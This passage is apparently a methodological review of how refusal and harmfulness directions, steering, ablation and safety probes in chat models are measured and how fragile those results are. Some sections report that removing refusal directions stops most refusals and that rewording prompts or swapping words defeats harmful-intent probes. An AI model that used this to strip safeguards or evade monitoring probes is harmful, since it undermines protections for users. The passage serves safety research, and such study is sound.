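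GSM-Symbolic, a test of mathematical reasoning, has this structure. Its developers took 100 school problems and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. They tested 25 models, found that accuracy consistently fell on the variants, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and treated the template as a random effect. Only 8 showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant in 4 of those 8. The other 12 models may still have got slightly worse, since 100 problems are too few to detect a small drop reliably.

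The size of the error depends on how alike the prompts in a group are. In Miller's examples, allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but added only about 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

The problem is harder when each condition uses a single dataset. If all the harmful prompts come from AdvBench and all the harmless ones from Alpaca, no statistical adjustment can separate harm from the other differences between the datasets, just as none could separate method from teacher in the school experiment.

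### A direction computed from one fixed set of prompts

Suppose a direction computed from 128 AdvBench and 128 Alpaca prompts makes a model refuse 90 of 100 new harmless requests. The margin of error, about 6 points, accounts for how the result might vary with other test requests of the same kind, but not with a different choice of the original 256 prompts, which would have produced a different direction. Calling this direction "the refusal direction" assumes that the choice of prompts doesn't matter.

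Drawing new prompts from the same dataset tests only part of that assumption. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied directions for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. With 200 to 500 samples of one prompt type, directions for the same behaviour were nearly identical, with cosines above 0.99. But the seven prompt types Braun compared produced distinct directions for the same behaviour. These directions steered the model about equally well, so two researchers could both report success with different directions.

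*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) separates two sources of variation in the circuits that researchers find, where a circuit is a set of model components that together perform a task. Resampling variance comes from drawing new prompts of the same kind, and rephrasing variance from rewording them. An improved search method greatly reduced resampling variance, but rephrasing variance is harder to remove because prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits.

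*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found instead that redrawing the prompts changed circuits more than paraphrasing them did. After redrawing, the average overlap between two circuits (the number of components they share divided by the number in either) was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their components. The two studies used different methods, and their disagreement is a good reason to measure the variance from both redrawing and paraphrasing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports "a general statistical fragility" across the field.

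### Repeated answers to one prompt

Chat models usually choose each word partly at random, so one prompt can produce many different answers. This randomness affects refusal counts in steering and removal tests, but not a direction computed from activations at the end of the prompt, because the model has not yet chosen any words at that point.

Suppose the probability of refusal varies evenly from 0 to 1 across a population of prompts. By Miller's calculation, differences between prompts then contribute 1/12 to the variance of a single answer, and randomness in answering contributes 1/6. A researcher who collects 10 answers to each of 100 prompts should report a standard error of

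√[(1/12 + 1/60) / 100] = 0.032

Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of √(0.25 / 1,000) = 0.016, half the correct value. With 100 answers per prompt, the correct value falls only to 0.029, because more answers reduce the randomness in answering but don't add prompts. The mistaken value falls to 0.005.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoids this mistake by treating each distinct prompt as the unit of evidence. Nadaf trained a model on bad advice in a narrow domain and found that 27.7% of its answers to other questions were misaligned, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. The figure comes from 2,100 answers to 83 distinct prompts. Treating all the answers as independent would narrow the interval to between 25.8% and 29.6%.

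Collecting one answer per prompt can also mislead researchers if they treat that answer as typical. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) compare this error to the fixed-effect fallacy. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 answers to each. The version of the prompt explained 36% of the variance in the ideas' originality, and repeated sampling explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4% and 34%. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the relative effects of prompt wording and repeated sampling will be the same for refusals as for another measure.

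### One model standing for all

A result from one model may be due to chance in its training. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in their random seeds. They measured gender bias by how closely the models' interpretation of pronouns followed the real proportions of men and women in 60 occupations. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed, so a researcher with only one copy could have found almost no bias or a great deal.

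They then tried to reduce the bias by training on text in which they had swapped the male and female pronouns. Using this text from the start of training appeared to lower the correlation by 0.06 to 0.07 more than adding it at the end. The strength of the evidence, as measured by the p-value (the probability of so large a difference arising by chance), depended on what they treated as a sample.

| Treated as a sample | p-value |
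|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Seeds and occupations | 0.132 |

An analysis that accounted only for variation between seeds would have shown a clear improvement. With both sources of random variation accounted for, the result was far from significant, just as min F′ can be non-significant when F1 is significant.

### What carries over from one model to another

Researchers who test several models still have to decide what counts as the same finding in each. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes along which a finding about a model's internal workings might carry over. The last column shows how each axis applies to refusal.

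| Axis | What the models have in common | Possible finding about refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Each model has a direction that causes refusal |
| Developmental | Components that appear at the same stage of training | The direction appears after a similar amount of training |
| Positional | Components in the same layer or at the same relative depth | The direction works best halfway through the layers |
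| Relational | Components that interact with others in the same way | An earlier harm signal activates the direction |
| Configurational | The same geometric arrangement | Harm and refusal directions meet at a similar angle |

A finding about a language model may generalize in some respects but not others. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens. Trott searched four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine random seeds per size. These heads consistently emerged after about 1,000 training steps, but their layer varied. In the smallest model, it was layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found a similar pattern in heads that help with ambiguous words. A claim that refusal depends on a particular layer could therefore fail in a retrained copy of the same model,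 even if the copy has a direction with the same function.

Trott deliberately chose a simple component and did not test what the heads contribute to the models' output. He also notes that available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because companies and laboratories build them for their own purposes. This makes it harder to treat models as a random effect than to treat people as one. When a study includes very few models, Lin recommends limiting conclusions about models to those tested and basing any wider claim on independent prompts from a defined population.

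### Why models and prompts need separate evidence

Trott mentions prompts only in a footnote, as a further source of variation, but for safety directions they matter at least as much as models. Most capable models represent topic and wording in some form, so a hundred models given the mismatched prompts from the worked example could all produce a direction that mixes harm with topic and wording. Their agreement would be like that of a hundred participants who had all read the same unrepresentative nouns. Arditi and colleagues found refusal directions in 13 models, which shows that the method works across models, but their prompts came from the same few datasets. Conversely, testing thousands of varied prompts on one Llama model cannot show what happens in Qwen.

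Models and prompts can also interact. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, transferred refusal directions between 11 models by fitting a linear map that predicts one model's activations from another's on the same prompts. They then compared the transferred direction with the receiving model's own refusal direction.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Share of the native steering effect |
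|---|---|
| School mathematics problems only | 2% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% |
| Ordinary questions plus harmful and harmless prompts from other datasets | 88% |
| Ordinary questions plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts | 102% |

This is good evidence that refusal directions correspond across models, but a researcher who had used only the mathematics problems would have concluded the opposite. Armstrong and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole models, which made them two to three times wider than resampling pairs of models would have. They drew new extraction prompts for each of five repetitions but kept the same test prompts, so the intervals do not measure how much the results would change with different test prompts.

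## What changes in a safety direction when the prompts are changed?

Joad and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the prompts, rather than running one set of contrast prompts on many models. They used eleven collections of requests that a chat model should decline. They extracted a direction from each, measured the angles between the directions, and tested whether all the directions affected refusal in the same way.

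### Eleven collections from four benchmarks

WildGuardMix, a dataset for training and testing safety filters, supplied general safety violations. SorryBench, a refusal benchmark, supplied hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. CoCoNot, a benchmark of requests that a model should not simply carry out, supplied unsafe requests and four kinds that are not necessarily harmful: those that treat the model as a person, require abilities it lacks, leave out essential information, or have no definite answer. The last collection was the unsafe questions from XSTest.

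Ten of the directions used harmless prompts from one pool in WildGuardMix. For the XSTest direction, both the harmful and harmless prompts came from XSTest, whose safe questions resemble its unsafe ones. Joad and colleagues averaged over 32 prompts per class in three chat models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B) and published the full set of cosines for Gemma.

Those cosines range from −0.06, between XSTest and incomplete requests, to 0.92, between hate speech and crimes. A clustering algorithm sorted the directions into a group of seven from safety collections and a group of four from the CoCoNot requests unrelated to harm. The published cosines average 0.71 within the safety group, 0.64 within the other group and 0.42 between the groups. The direction from CoCoNot's unsafe requests is closer to the four SorryBench directions (average cosine 0.85) than to the other CoCoNot directions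 (0.64), so the grouping does not simply follow the benchmarks.

The direction depends heavily on the kind of refusal, but it can be much more stable across ordinary harmful requests. The directions for hate speech, crimes, inappropriate topics and CoCoNot's unsafe requests have pairwise cosines between 0.81 and 0.92. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report even closer agreement in *RAS*, with a mean cosine of 0.939 across five prompt sets on one Llama model. They use such directions to check how much refusal survives when developers modify a model, and small changes of angle may not matter for that purpose.

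Safety directions from different collections may agree partly because the collections share prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports removing 143 of 720 harmful instructions because they overlapped with its test prompts, compared with 10 of 18,793 in its harmless training pool. Public collections of harmful prompts are small and cover many of the same topics, so a researcher who switches collections may still be using some of the same requests.

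### Correcting a cosine for noise

A direction computed from 32 prompts per class contains sampling error, which lowers its cosine with any other direction. Suppose unlimited prompts from two collections would give the directions A and B, but the researcher observes a = A + e and b = B + f, where e and f are errors. If the errors are unrelated, they don't change the dot product a · b on average, but they make a and b longer. The cosine is the dot product divided by both lengths, so it gets smaller.

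To estimate the size of the error, the researcher can extract the direction twice from separate samples of the same collection and take the cosine between the two results. This split-half cosine is approximately |A|²/|a|², the share of the squared length that is not error. With split-half cosines r1 and r2 for the two collections, the corrected value is

cos_true = cos_observed / √(r1 × r2)

If the observed cosine is 0.5 and both split-half cosines are 0.8, the corrected cosine is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. This formula assumes that each half has as many prompts as were used to compute each direction being compared. If the researcher split those prompts in half, such as 32 prompts into two groups of 16, the direction from each half would be noisier than the full direction. Replacing each split-half cosine r with 2r/(1 + r) adjusts for this, raising 0.8 to 0.89 and giving a corrected cosine of 0.56.

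Noise explains little of the difference between the directions that Joad and colleagues found. When they repeatedly drew 32 prompts per class from one category, the resulting directions had average cosines of 0.956 to 0.990. A separate split-half analysis gave 0.92. Even using 0.92 for both collections, correcting for noise raises an observed cosine of 0.5 only to 0.54.

The within-category figures are slightly too high because some pools were small. The hate speech pool held 47 prompts, so any two samples of 32 share at least 17 prompts and about 22 on average. Allowing for this overlap lowers the hate speech figure from 0.989 to roughly 0.97, which hardly affects the correction.

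Changing the source of the prompts changed the direction much more than drawing new prompts from the same source. Joad and colleagues computed a reference direction from a pool of nearly 20,000 prompts, and directions computed from small samples of that pool had an average cosine of 0.96 with it. A direction from XSTest had an average cosine of 0.70 with directions from the pool, although both came from comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones.

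### What a shared harmless pool does to a cosine

Subtracting the same harmless average from every harmful average raises the cosines between the resulting directions. Suppose a model had three activations that each respond to one topic, and none that responds to harm. Two harmful sets have the averages (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the harmless pool has the average (0, 0, 1). The two directions are then (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 0.5. This similarity comes entirely from the shared harmless pool. If the model had a fourth such activation, and the two directions used separate harmless sets on the third and fourth topics, their cosine would be 0.

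The near-zero cosine expected of random directions is therefore the wrong baseline for ten of the eleven directions. Unrelated sets of prompts could produce cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. The noise correction does not solve this problem. It also assumes that the errors in the directions are unrelated, but directions computed from the same harmless sample have related errors.

The published cosines suggest this matters in practice. The next table averages each safety direction's cosines with the four CoCoNot directions unrelated to harm. All four directions compare CoCoNot prompts with WildGuardMix prompts.

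| Safety direction | Source of harmful prompts | Source of harmless prompts | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | XSTest | XSTest | 0.12 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 0.24 |
| SorryBench (average of four) | SorryBench | WildGuardMix | 0.48 |
| CoCoNot, unsafe requests | CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | 0.64 |

The SorryBench directions are twice as close to the four CoCoNot directions as the WildGuardMix direction is, even though a request for hateful text has little in common with a request that leaves out essential information. One explanation is that the SorryBench and CoCoNot directions both include whatever distinguishes other benchmarks from WildGuardMix. The XSTest and WildGuardMix directions each compare prompts within one benchmark, so most of that difference cancels out. Joad and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the collections also differ in content.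 Repeating the extraction with a different harmless pool for each collection would show whether the explanation is correct.

In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an informal study of the open model OLMo 3, Maruyama and Pace compared seven categories of harm with one pool of Alpaca prompts. Much the same pattern of similarities between the categories' directions was already present at the first training checkpoint, when the model could hardly have learned about harm. This gives some further reason to doubt that the similarities reflect a learned concept of harm.

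### Steering along the eleven directions

Joad and colleagues compared the directions' effects on 200 test prompts, half of them harmful. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. At the main steering strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each kind. Results on the other models were similar, except that the direction from incomplete requests had almost no effect on Qwen. They concluded that all the directions work like a single control knob for refusal.

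Much of this agreement is a ceiling effect, because refusal rates cannot differ much when every direction makes the model refuse nearly everything. At a lower strength, Gemma refused 91% to 99% of harmful prompts with all eleven directions, but over-refusal depended on the prompts used to derive the direction. It was 38% to 40% for the four directions unrelated to harm and 56% to 82% for the seven safety directions. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the near-identical results appear only at high strength.

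The choice of direction also changed the reasons the models gave for refusing. When Gemma was steered along the direction from requests that treat the model as a person, all of its refusals cited its limits as a machine. With the WildGuardMix direction, all of them cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker on Llama, where safety was the most common reason with both directions. Counting only refusals would miss this difference.

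### The removal tests

Joad and colleagues then deleted each direction at every layer, replacing each activation vector x with x − (x · r)r, where r is the direction scaled to length 1. They tested each model on prompts it normally refused, drawn from all eleven collections, and counted how many it stopped refusing. The table shows some of the results from their appendix.

| Prompts behind the deleted direction | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
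|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| SorryBench, crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| CoCoNot, incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| XSTest | 91.8% | 39.8% | 1.3% |
| Three from each of the eleven collections (mean of five draws) | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Short questions that the model refuses curtly (mean of five draws) | 51.4% | 65.5% | 78.9% |
| A curated set from WildGuardMix | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |

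In Joad and colleagues' experiments, a direction that sampled all eleven collections equally did better than most single-collection directions, but the direction from a curated set, drawn from WildGuardMix alone, did better than its average on every model. The equally sampled direction averaged 35% to 46%, and its five draws on Qwen ranged from 16.8% to 63.8%. The main text reports 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1% for the mixed direction, and concludes that directions from single collections transfer poorly while one from all eleven transfers broadly. According to the appendix, those figures belong to other directions. The 87.1% is the curated set's result on Qwen, and the other two are the best of five draws of short questions.

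The results therefore don't show that variety of sources makes a direction general. The sharpest contrast in the table is between two directions that both came from WildGuardMix and used 32 prompts per class. Removing the ordinary direction stopped 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, while removing the one from the curated set stopped 75.8%. The curators selected prompts using the dataset's labels for whether a recorded response was a refusal, but Joad and colleagues do not establish why this set worked so much better.

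The low figures also do not show that each direction is specific to its own kind of prompt. A specific direction would work on prompts like those used to derive it and fail on others. On Gemma, removing the WildGuardMix direction stopped only 2.5% of refusals even among prompts from the seven safety collections. Steering along that direction had made Gemma refuse everything, so it was sufficient for refusal even though Gemma's refusals hardly depended on it.

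The main text also describes a "safety-derived direction" whose removal eliminates most safety refusals. Removing it from Gemma cut refusals to zero for hate speech, crimes and inappropriate topics and to 11% for WildGuardMix, while 34% to 45% remained for the four kinds of request unrelated to harm. This cannot be the WildGuardMix direction that stopped only 1.8% of refusals. It may be the direction from the curated set, which stopped 95.7% of Gemma's safety refusals and 25% of the others in the detailed results. This result is the study's best evidence about scope, and it suggests that refusals of harmful requests have much in common and that refusals for other reasons depend partly on something else.

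### Topic or reason for refusing

The eleven collections differ in both subject and reason for refusing, so either could explain the angles between the directions. Joad and colleagues had a language model label the subject of every prompt that should be declined, without telling it which collection the prompt came from. They sorted the labels into 18 subjects. The largest, violence and weapons, covered 12% of the prompts, and politics and law appeared in all eleven collections. They concluded that subject alone cannot explain the angles.

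This rules out the simplest explanation, in which each collection covers one subject. But a difference in means depends on the proportion of each subject in a collection. Two collections that both contain politics and violence will still have different averages if one is mostly politics and the other mostly violence. The labels also covered only the prompts that should be declined, so they give no information about how those prompts differ in subject from the harmless pool.

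To test this question more directly, Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite the 32 prompts used to extract a direction, keeping their subject but changing them to elicit a different kind of refusal. They extracted a new direction from the rewritten prompts, steered Gemma along it on 50 harmful prompts, and counted the refusals that gave the intended reason.

| Rewriting | Intended reason, unsteered | Intended reason, steered |
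|---|---|---|
| Unsafe request to one beyond the model's abilities | 6 | 26 |
| Unsafe request to an unclear one | 14 | 11 |
| Unsafe request to one needing another medium | 6 | 5 |
| Unclear request to an unsafe one | 26 | 33 |
| Request beyond the model's abilities to an unsafe one | 26 | 31 |
| Request needing another medium to an unsafe one | 26 | 30 |

Only the first rewriting had a large effect. Gains of 4 to 7 responses out of 50 are weak evidence, especially without a comparison with steering along the original direction. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing. The experiment supports the claim that this reason can change while the subject stays the same, but they do not report the cosines between the directions from the original and rewritten prompts, which they would also need to show whether the reason or the subject determines the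 geometry.

### Harmful prompts or refused prompts

Researchers can label their contrast prompts by content (harmful or harmless) or by behaviour (refused or answered). The two labels agree for most prompts, and many studies discard the exceptions. The exceptions are useful because they make it possible to vary refusal while keeping harmfulness the same. Joad and colleagues compared three contrasts on Gemma:

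- refused harmful prompts minus answered harmless prompts, which varies both harm and refusal
- refused harmful prompts minus answered harmful prompts, which varies refusal among harmful prompts
- refused harmless prompts minus answered harmless prompts, which varies refusal among harmless prompts

The usual contrast, which varies both harm and refusal, had a cosine of 0.47 with the contrast between refused and answered harmful prompts, but only 0.10 with the contrast between refused and answered harmless prompts. The last two contrasts, which are meant to vary refusal alone, had a cosine of 0.28 with each other. Correcting for noise with the study's split-half figures raises these values to at most 0.53, 0.12 and 0.34. If refusal had a single direction whatever its cause, the two refusal-only contrasts should have been nearly parallel. However, the answered harmful prompts may be milder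 than the refused ones, so comparing them might not hold harm completely constant.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues used the same four groups to study where in a prompt information about harmfulness and refusal appears. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template's closing tokens. Harmful prompts that the model answered resembled refused harmful prompts at the end of the instruction, but resembled answered harmless prompts at the end of the whole prompt. Harmless prompts that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. Activations therefore varied with harmfulness at the end of the instruction and with refusal at the end of the whole prompt.

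For Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions from these two positions had a cosine of only about 0.1. Steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so checking for refusals could not distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. A direction may therefore measure refusal on new topics better than it measures harm.

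The separation also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) read activations at the same two positions for 300 AdvBench prompts and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of conversations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in late layers. The prompts and labels were the same at every layer, so the difference came entirely from the choice of layer.

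Reading activations at the last token of the instruction could add punctuation to the difference in means, because that token might be a full stop in one dataset and an ordinary word in another. The template's closing tokens avoid this problem because they are the same for every prompt.

Chua and colleagues avoided some of these problems by extracting a refusal direction from the model's responses. They compared refusals of harmful prompts with harmful answers they obtained by removing the refusal direction. This comparison cancels out differences in the content of the prompts.

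In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) labelled prompts only by whether the model refused them. They studied four models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering. They generated up to 25 answers to each of 1,946 prompts, many of them borderline, then subtracted the average activations for prompts that a model consistently answered from those for prompts that it consistently refused. Removing the resulting direction increased harmful answers in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and it typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. The different labels may have contributed to these results, but the study also used a different type of model, so it cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

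### What single words do

Wording can change a model's activations even when the request stays the same. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured this in eight chat models with up to 27 billion parameters. They added one word at a time to the end of each of 96 prompts, using 24 harm words, such as "bomb", and 24 neutral words of matching length, such as "garden". To extract a direction, they subtracted the activations for the neutral version from those for the harmful version, which cancels everything else in the prompt.

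This is a crossed design like those in psycholinguistics, with prompts and words in place of participants and words. It splits each difference in activations into four parts:

difference = shared part + prompt part + word part + interaction

The direction is the average change in activations, over all prompts and words, when a harm word is added. In the model that the researchers studied most closely, this shared part made up 30% of the change's squared length at one token position. The part that depends on the prompt made up 32%, the part that depends on the word 15%, and the interaction between the two 23%.

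The direction still predicted behaviour on prompts and words that were not used to extract it, with activations moving along it the expected way in 95% of cases. Subtracting it from the activations on prompts with an added harm word lowered refusal by 9 to 28 percentage points across the eight models, while subtracting random directions of the same length changed refusal by at most 2 points.

Zhang and colleagues then added each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse, and ranked the words by how far they moved the activations along the direction. Two halves of the 48 prompts gave almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But when the researchers repeated the scan with 40 ordinary harmless prompts that the model almost never refused, the new ranking's correlation with the original was only 0.32. "Gun" fell from the 98th percentile to the 65th,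 and "shoot" from the 91st to the 25th. The agreement between the two halves therefore shows that 48 prompts are enough for a stable ranking on prompts of that kind, but not that the ranking will hold for other kinds.

The researchers also took natural, harmless prompts that a model tended to refuse and replaced the highest-ranked content word in each with a low-ranked synonym. As a control, they replaced a word that had almost no effect on the direction.

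| Test | Change in refusal across models |
|---|---|
| Adding a harm word at the end of a harmful prompt | +10 to +49 points |
| Replacing the highest-ranked word in a harmless prompt | −5 to −29 points |
| Replacing a word with almost no effect in a harmless prompt | −1 to −5 points |
| Replacing the key word in a harmful prompt | −8 to −23 points |

Some of these replacements changed the request as well as its wording. Two other language models checked whether the edited prompts still asked for the same thing, and accepted only 33% and 53% of the replacements guided by the ranking. Among the pairs that both accepted, replacing the word lowered refusal by 5 to 20 points for harmless prompts and 1 to 10 points for harmful ones. Wording therefore affects refusal, but by less than the headline figures, particularly for harmful requests.

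Zhang and colleagues built their direction from harm words, so its sensitivity to words is expected, and they did not measure how much of a direction built from AdvBench and Alpaca is due to vocabulary. Their study still complicates the use of matched pairs, because if particular words partly cause refusal, matching the vocabulary of harmful and harmless prompts removes a real cause of refusal along with the unwanted difference between datasets. A direction from matched pairs may therefore measure harm better but capture less of why the model refuses.

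### One direction or many

The title of Arditi and colleagues' paper claims that a single direction mediates refusal. The direction they found passed both steering and removal tests, but this doesn't rule out other directions that would also pass.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many other directions do. Its method searches for directions by optimization instead of subtracting averages. It looks for several directions at right angles to one another, v1, v2 and so on, such that every combination

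r = λ1v1 + λ2v2 + …, with no λ below zero

also controls refusal. The set of all such combinations is called a concept cone. To test a cone, the researchers sampled 256 directions from it and removed each one in turn. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

v1 and v2 both control refusal even though they are at right angles, with a cosine of 0, so a low cosine between directions from two prompt collections is not enough to show that the model refuses the two kinds of request by different mechanisms. Each collection may have led to a different part of the same cone. Joad and colleagues' steering results fit this explanation, but their removal tests on Gemma, where removing most of the single-collection directions had almost no effect, do not.

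Joad and colleagues offer a different account, in which each direction combines a shared core of features with others specific to one kind of refusal. For each of eleven prompt collections, they listed the 1,000 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma that best separated refused from answered prompts, and they report that 893 features in one layer appear on all eleven lists. That number cannot be right, because two of the lists for that layer share only 767 features. An overlap of that size still suggests a large common component. However, ten of the collections again shared a harmless pool, so a feature could rank highly in all ten just because it rarely fires on that pool.

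## Do probes trained on one collection of prompts work on another?

Developers want a probe to flag harmful requests that are not in any dataset, so its accuracy on new collections matters more than its accuracy on the collections it was trained on. Wang and colleagues measured both in seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each pairing of a harmful dataset with a harmless one, they first trained a probe on 80% of the prompts and tested it on the rest. Accuracy exceeded 98% for every pairing.

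They then trained probes on Alpaca plus one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested the probes on HarmBench, AdvBench and Dolly, a collection of harmless everyday prompts. The table gives the range across the seven models.

| Harmful training set | Accuracy on the training datasets | Dolly prompts passed as harmless | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught |
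|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99–100% | 79–88% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99% | 89–95% | 0–8% | 0.4–15% |

A developer who tested only on the training datasets would have expected an almost perfect filter. The problem persisted in larger models, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had the lowest AdvBench figure.

### What the probes responded to

Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned wording. They trained a naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short word sequences without using the model's activations. It scored between 84% and 100% on prompts from the training datasets, usually above 95%. A probe could therefore score highly from wording alone, although this does not prove that these probes did.

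In the next experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each prompt and kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detected harm should have classified these cleaned prompts as harmless, but the probes did so for only 8% to 37% of them. GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench prompts without changing their meaning, and the probes classified 83% to 100% of the reworded prompts as harmless.

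This is good evidence that the probes relied heavily on the form of the prompts. But Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some cleaned prompts may have been closer to nonsense than to ordinary requests. They also did not test reworded versions of the original harmful prompts. If the probes had still flagged those, content must have played some part; otherwise, form alone would explain the results.

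The probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, such as the question about killing a Python process. Wang and colleagues attribute these false alarms to trigger words.

### A misplaced threshold or a wrong direction

AdvBench and HarmBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is a hit rate, the share of harmful prompts that score above the probe's threshold. A low hit rate can mean either that the threshold is wrong for the new prompts or that the direction doesn't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe scores its harmless training prompts near 0 and its harmful ones near 10, with the threshold at 5. If every harmful prompt in a new collection scores 4, the hit rate is 0%, whatever the harmless prompts score. If the new harmless prompts score 1, the direction still separates the two kinds perfectly, and lowering the threshold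 to 2.5 solves the problem. If they also score 4, no threshold can separate them from the harmful prompts.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores, and it does not depend on the classification threshold.

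Wang and colleagues reported accuracy for the new datasets, not AUC, but their Dolly results set limits on what it could have been. Call the hit rate h and the false alarm rate f. Every flagged harmful prompt scores higher than every unflagged harmless one, and every unflagged harmful prompt scores lower than every flagged harmless one. The order of the remaining pairs is unknown, so

h(1 − f) ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − f(1 − h)

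A probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model caught none of the HarmBench prompts and flagged 10.2% of the Dolly prompts. Those two rates are consistent with any AUC from 0 to 0.90. For the smaller Llama model, a probe trained on BeaverTailsEval and tested on AdvBench and Dolly could have an AUC anywhere from 0.36 to 0.92. The published figures could therefore come from a fairly good direction with a badly placed threshold, or from a direction that usually ranks harmless prompts as more harmful than harmful ones.

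The failure is probably due partly to poor ranking, not just a misplaced threshold. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful prompts than of Dolly's harmless ones. Random scores would have done at least as well on average. *The Illusion of Intent* reports a clearer ranking failure. A probe's AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after lexical ablation, the removal of telltale words. With an AUC that low, a harmful prompt almost always scores below a harmless one, and changing the threshold does not change that order.

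### Questions and commands

The probes may have learned to tell questions from commands, though Wang and colleagues did not test this. ForbiddenQuestions and most of BeaverTailsEval consist of questions, while Alpaca consists largely of commands. HarmBench also consists largely of commands, and *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced AdvBench, describes that dataset's harmful behaviours as "formulated as instructions". A probe that learned from the training data that questions are harmful and commands are harmless would miss most of AdvBench and HarmBench.

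Two other results fit this explanation. First, probes on the first layer scored 94% to 98% on the training datasets, even though the last token's activations there contain little beyond the token itself and a rough mixture of the words before it. A question mark at the end of a prompt would be enough to separate harmful from harmless prompts. Second, XSTest's safe prompts are all questions, so sentence type could account for some of the false alarms that Wang and colleagues attribute to trigger words.

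Dolly contains many questions, so a probe that used sentence type alone would probably have flagged more than the observed 5% to 21%. Sentence type may still be one of several differences that the probes picked up.

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) trained only on instructions and found much better transfer. The directions were computed from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts in 12 small models. Llorente-Saguer first removed the final punctuation, because a full stop alone nearly separated the two datasets. The best method had an average AUC of 0.982 on a test set that included three sources absent from training: HarmBench, XSTest and JailbreakBench (another collection of harmful requests).

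That figure may overstate how well the probe transfers, because the test set also contained new prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca, and because XSTest's questions differ in form from harmful commands. Different directions can also each have a high AUC. Llorente-Saguer found that two ways of reading activations from the same prompts and layer gave directions about 73 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.29. Each direction still had an AUC above 0.9 on activations read the other way.

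### Leaving out one dataset at a time

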